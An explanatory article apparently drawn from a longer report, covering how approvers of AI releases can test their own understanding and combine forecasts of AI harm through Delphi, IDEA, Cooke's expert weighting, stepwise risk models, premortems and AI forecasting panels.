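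Under the proposal, the approver signs a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. They have to understand the system and its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and why the company is making this decision rather than another. They have to show that they can reason about, explain, challenge and revise each of these, and predict how it would change. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each gap. An approver may not need to know how a model works internally if only its test results matter. But if the decision depends on a gap, they have to close it, justify relying on somebody who does understand, or not make the decision.

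For the imaginary robotics company whose coding agent writes software for robots, the draft tests include:

- With the safety documents closed, reconstruct how bad code could lead to an injury or a financial loss.
- Find the two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.
- Predict what would happen under changes that an expert has kept secret until the test, such as halving the number of people who review the agent's code.
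- Before the result of each red-team attack arrives, write down a prediction and a confidence level, then compare them with what happened.

The red-team test comes closest to measuring probability skill, and it meets one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions because the results arrive quickly. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be especially important. They have designed the tests but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers. In the trial so far, four researchers spent 12 weeks playing the roles of expert and approver. Writing the statements made them admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had worked on themselves. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts would improve.

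The pass mark for the red-team test also seems too lenient. An approver passes if every surprise relates to a gap already in the register, so someone who lists enough gaps could pass while predicting badly. A stricter test would score the probabilities that approvers give. Suppose an approver makes 20 predictions with 90% confidence and fails if five or more are wrong. A well-calibrated approver would fail about 4% of the time, and one who is right only 75% of the time would fail about 59% of the time. These failure rates assume that the results are independent, but red-team attacks that exploit the same weakness tend to succeed or fail together.

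The proposal will be harder to use in large organisations, where a chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that this trust is justified. Each person in the chain could predict the same red-team results before seeing them and log the predictions, so that the executive can see whose have been accurate.

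## Structured judgement, pooled forecasts and AI forecasters

An executive can use a log of scored predictions to see whose judgement to trust, but the organisation still has to combine several people's judgements into one forecast. In an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker can easily sway everyone else's estimates towards their own. Several structured procedures are designed to prevent this.

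### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the steps:

1. Every expert gets the same briefing.
2. Each expert privately gives an estimate and writes down the reasons for it.
3. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons behind unusual answers, without naming anyone.
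4. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a director. But three rounds typically take three to four months, and a company may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The company could avoid this delay by asking the panel in advance what the risk would be under each of several possible test results.

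IDEA, a newer variant, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question alone. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss one another's answers, mainly to find out whether they have read the question differently or know different things. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

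Before averaging, the facilitator adjusts each expert's range to the same level of confidence. For example, an expert's best guess might be 10 attacks, with 60% confidence that the number will be between 5 and 20. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), which gives 2.5 to 25.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on questions about natural resources in which pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones. The discussion round removed ambiguities in the questions and improved the estimates further. Discussion probably helps less when people understand each other and still disagree, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where months of debate about AI hardly changed anyone's mind.

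### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The experts answer *seed questions* from their field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

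These values create four bins, and over many questions the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If nₖ of an expert's N answers land in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should, the method compares the two as follows:

**T = 2 × the sum over bins of nₖ × ln(nₖ ÷ (N × pₖ))**

**weight ∝ C × I if C is at least the cut-off, otherwise 0**

C, the accuracy score, is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. I, the information score, is higher for narrower ranges, and a score twice as high means ranges roughly half as wide. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

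Here is an invented panel with ten seed questions and no cut-off:

| Expert | Answers in each bin | C | I | C × I | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 64% |
| Ben | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 36% |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

Carl gives the narrowest ranges, but the truth falls outside them six times out of ten, when it should do so only once, so he gets almost no weight. Experts on real panels differ even more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that, across 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

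Researchers can rarely check the forecasts a panel was set up to make, so they test the method by cross-validation. They calculate the weights from 80% of the seed questions, score the combined forecast on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies.

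The gain came from narrower ranges. The average accuracy score on the held-out questions was lower with Cooke's weights than with equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), although both were good. The comparison may also favour Cooke's method because it measures success by C × I, the same product that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raised this objection to an earlier comparison. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a logarithmic score on 45 older studies and found that a pooling method based on Bayes' rule beat Cooke's weights more often than not.

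A simpler improvement is to combine experts' full ranges with equal weight and take the median. Cooke and colleagues found that this gave predictions 46% closer to the truth than averaging the experts' best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, while the median of the combined ranges was close to the true figure of 200. A release committee could use this method by asking each member for a range.

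### Why a weight may not carry over to a new harm

Cross-validation shows that weights carry over between questions in the same study, such as from one food-safety question to another. An overseer forecasting a new kind of harm has no past cases from which to write seed questions, and has to use something else, such as benchmark scores.

The record on AI suggests that weighting forecasters by their past accuracy could backfire. Weights based on accuracy on 2022 questions about AI benchmarks would have favoured domain experts over superforecasters, yet the superforecasters later most accurately predicted how beginners would do in the laboratory with AI models. Predicting test scores seems to require different skills from predicting what people will do with a model, or at least to reward different biases.

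Related seed questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If language models suddenly improve, forecasters will misjudge many benchmark results at once, and the scoring formula will count one surprise as many separate errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the usual formula rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

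Even if the questions are independent, there may be too few of them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten questions can be enough to identify someone like Carl, but not to reliably distinguish Ana from Ben. For a new harm, it seems safer to use seed questions only to identify people who are badly overconfident, and to weight everyone else equally.

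### Splitting a harm into steps

Panels can also supply the numbers for a risk model that splits a harm into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which the nonprofit SaferAI led, built such models for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one it calculates:

**expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success**

**P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …**

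The steps come from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and then gaining more privileges. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts went through two rounds of IDEA. They estimated the model's ten factors assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve a given hacking task, then repeated this for harder tasks. With five tasks, a full set is 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. The team had invited 43 experts, so those who accepted may not be typical.

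The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert, who seems to have overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

For the other scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five different experts. In two of the nine, the resulting estimates showed current AI *lowering* the risk. This was partly because the model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower than the baseline's. Cutting off a long tail of very high losses lowers the average even if nothing else changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sensibly recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

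Experts on cyberattacks have decades of incidents to draw on, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that panels on biological attacks have no such record and must reason about attacks that have never happened. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with six parameters, including how many people could make a virus and how many of them would try. It estimates that if AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be 1%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%.

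The number of steps in a forecast can matter as much as the probability assigned to each. In 2006, Matthew Bunn used a model with illustrative figures to put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at 29% over ten years. John Mueller later listed 20 barriers that terrorists would have to overcome. A single attempt would succeed about one time in a million if they had an even chance at each barrier, and about one time in 3.5 billion if they had a one-in-three chance at each. A long list of steps can make almost anything look impossible, especially if the forecaster ignores that attackers who fail at one step can try again or find another route.

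People also fail to notice what a diagram leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several main branches, the share people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

### When several teams analyse the same plant

Two European exercises tested how much a risk figure depends on who calculates it. *Uncertainties in Chemical Risk Assessment* (1992), by Aniello Amendola, Sergio Contini and Ioannis Ziomas, describes the first, in which 11 teams analysed the same ammonia installation and produced risk estimates that differed by orders of magnitude. About ten years later, seven teams analysed an ammonia store in the ASSURANCE project. Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues reported in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical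 Establishments* (2002) that the teams again differed greatly on how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be.

These professionals were working on a well-understood chemical and had long records of how often pipes and valves fail. AI risk models have much weaker data, so an approver who receives a figure such as "0.37% a year" from one team should assume that another team could have produced one 10 or 100 times higher or lower.

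The ASSURANCE teams that worked with probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most. Risk models of AI may likewise be more useful for deciding which safeguard to build first than for showing that a risk is below a limit. If an approval depends on a limit, a second team could estimate the risk without seeing the first team's work, and comparing the two estimates would show how far the figure can be trusted.

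### Premortems and scenarios

Any risk model leaves out harms that nobody thought of. One remedy is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Before a launch, the leader tells the team to imagine that a year has passed and the project has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

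Klein wrote that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. In the experiments behind this claim, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations when they treated an outcome as certain, but didn't check whether the explanations were correct. In a later experiment, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other techniques, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence would help an overconfident committee, but it doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Still, a premortem takes little enough effort to be worth doing for the list of harms alone.

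Writing detailed scenarios has a similar benefit, but a good story is known to seem more likely than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during 1983. Those who considered the break alone gave it an average chance of 0.14%. Others gave a 0.47% chance to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Philip Tetlock later found that when political experts worked through many scenarios for a country's future, their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

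In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do half of this for terrorism. In 2024, the government had them estimate their losses from a car bomb that would spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model but haven't tested whether it makes forecasts more accurate. The underwriters could still overestimate the probability of a vivid scenario, so it would help to have them first estimate the probability of the whole category, such as "any attack that contaminates a city centre", and treat that as the upper limit for the scenario.

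### Asking for very small probabilities

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the organisers of the 2022 tournament, says that people usually treat the tiny chance of a rare event as zero but overestimate it when asked about it.

The way a question is asked can greatly change the forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it first showed people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The second figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe, because examples of tiny probabilities pull answers down, while a scale from 0 to 100 pulls them up. Professionals' answers may vary less with the format, and an overseer could easily check by asking each adviser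 in both formats.

Specialists have trouble with such questions too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who had to estimate thousands of probabilities for a rare cancer of the oesophagus. They found it hard to picture a hundred patients with a given set of symptoms, and when they marked several answers on one line, they tended to space the marks neatly. The researchers had more success with questions written in ordinary language and a scale with both words and numbers.

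The rule for combining forecasts also matters more when the probabilities are small. Suppose three advisers estimate the probability of a harm at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 3.4%, about 34 times as high. If the overseer finds all three equally credible, the average is the right figure for calculating expected harm. The median disregards the only high estimate, although taking a median usually improves forecasts of ordinary events. An organisation should choose its rule before it sees the estimates, or it may choose the rule that gives the answer it prefers.

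### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, which would remove much of the cost of these methods. By July 2026 they had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are about data series such as share prices. The top system, built by Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

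The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, pointed out that its human forecasts dated from 2024. Because people and AI systems answered different questions, comparing them requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also objected to comparing new AI systems with human forecasts that were two years old.

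Another objection is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, did significantly worse on these questions than the market price. This comparison is a little harsh, because it uses a price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. Someone who just copied the price they saw would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so the best AI system seems to improve on the price about as much as the best people do.

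Having the market price matters more for weaker systems. The benchmark's own baseline models scored about 68 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always answering 50%. Most questions overseers have to answer, such as whether a new model will help criminals, have no market price. Systems that search the web should do better than these baselines, but a high rank on ForecastBench doesn't show how well they would do on questions without a market price.

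### Growth that suddenly breaks

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a kind of question on which more capable models forecast worse. They gave about 30 models the early part of a simulated epidemic, in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them. The models gave a range of values for later case numbers. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks tended to forecast worse (a correlation of −0.62). When the numbers grew linearly before a similar break, the more capable models tended to forecast better (+0.61).

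The stronger models identified the exponential growth and raised the upper end of their forecast ranges, but hardly changed the lower end. When the growth stopped, the upper end was far too high. The same thing happened with real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and 1,339 measles seasons. For Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's output included the possibility that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

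Yes-or-no questions hide this problem. On a question about whether cases will exceed 1,000, a forecaster who expects 2,000 and one who expects two billion can get the same score. When Merrill and colleagues scored some of the same forecasts as yes-or-no answers, the more capable models did better. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

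AI risk may well involve this kind of growth. For instance, AI-assisted fraud could double every few months until banks change their checks. But following the trend has so far worked better for AI progress than expecting a slowdown, so the finding doesn't mean that an overseer should lower every AI forecast. In the measles data, the stronger models' high upper figures also matched the real peaks better, and did badly because most seasons were mild. A health official might gladly accept overestimates in mild seasons. The models in the study were much weaker than today's best, so nobody knows whether the pattern still holds.

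### Using AI to forecast AI risk

Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi with language models as the experts. In one test, a panel of five AI "experts" predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a hacking benchmark, given the results of other agents. The predictions of the two leading models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other agents' scores. But the panel relied heavily on being given the agents' names, and on one benchmark its largest error was for an agent that was better than every agent whose results it was given, which is the situation an approver faces with a new leading model. The experts' plausible ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

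AI panels may also give lower risk estimates than human ones. For ransomware attacks on small companies, SaferAI's AI estimators gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but quantities up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences meant that the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI estimate. Nobody knows which group was right. In a rerun, Lorenz and Fritz traced part of the gap to an ambiguous question, and after Lorenz and Fritz clarified it, the two panels gave consistent answers.

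This suggests that AI panels would be useful for trying out questions before human experts spend weeks on them. An overseer could also use one to rerun a finished study whenever a new test result arrives. Relying on an AI panel for the final figure is riskier. Five copies of one model with different job descriptions are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. If the panel runs on the model under review, or a close relative, the forecast may also share the model's blind spots.

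Combining people and AI has a better record. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and colleagues randomly gave 991 people one of three AI assistants to help with forecasting questions. Two were versions of a leading model, one instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third was a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either version of the leading model were 24–28% more accurate than those with the weaker model. The badly instructed assistant helped about as much as the well-instructed one, which is worrying because it suggests that people gained from the model's knowledge or numbers rather than from better reasoning. The study also used only six questions, and one of them strongly affected the results.

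In a larger trial, part of a US intelligence competition, 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 questions over eight months. Daniel Benjamin, Fred Morstatter and colleagues reported in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023) that skilled forecasters who could see a statistical model's predictions were more accurate than those who saw only historical data. None of these trials involved overseers of AI systems or included questions about harm from AI.

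The order in which people and machines see each other's answers may matter too. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed two language models the median human forecast and let them revise their own. The models' forecasts became 17–28% more accurate, but averaging the original human and machine forecasts worked better still. An overseer could therefore write down a forecast before looking at the AI's, then average the two and keep a record of both.
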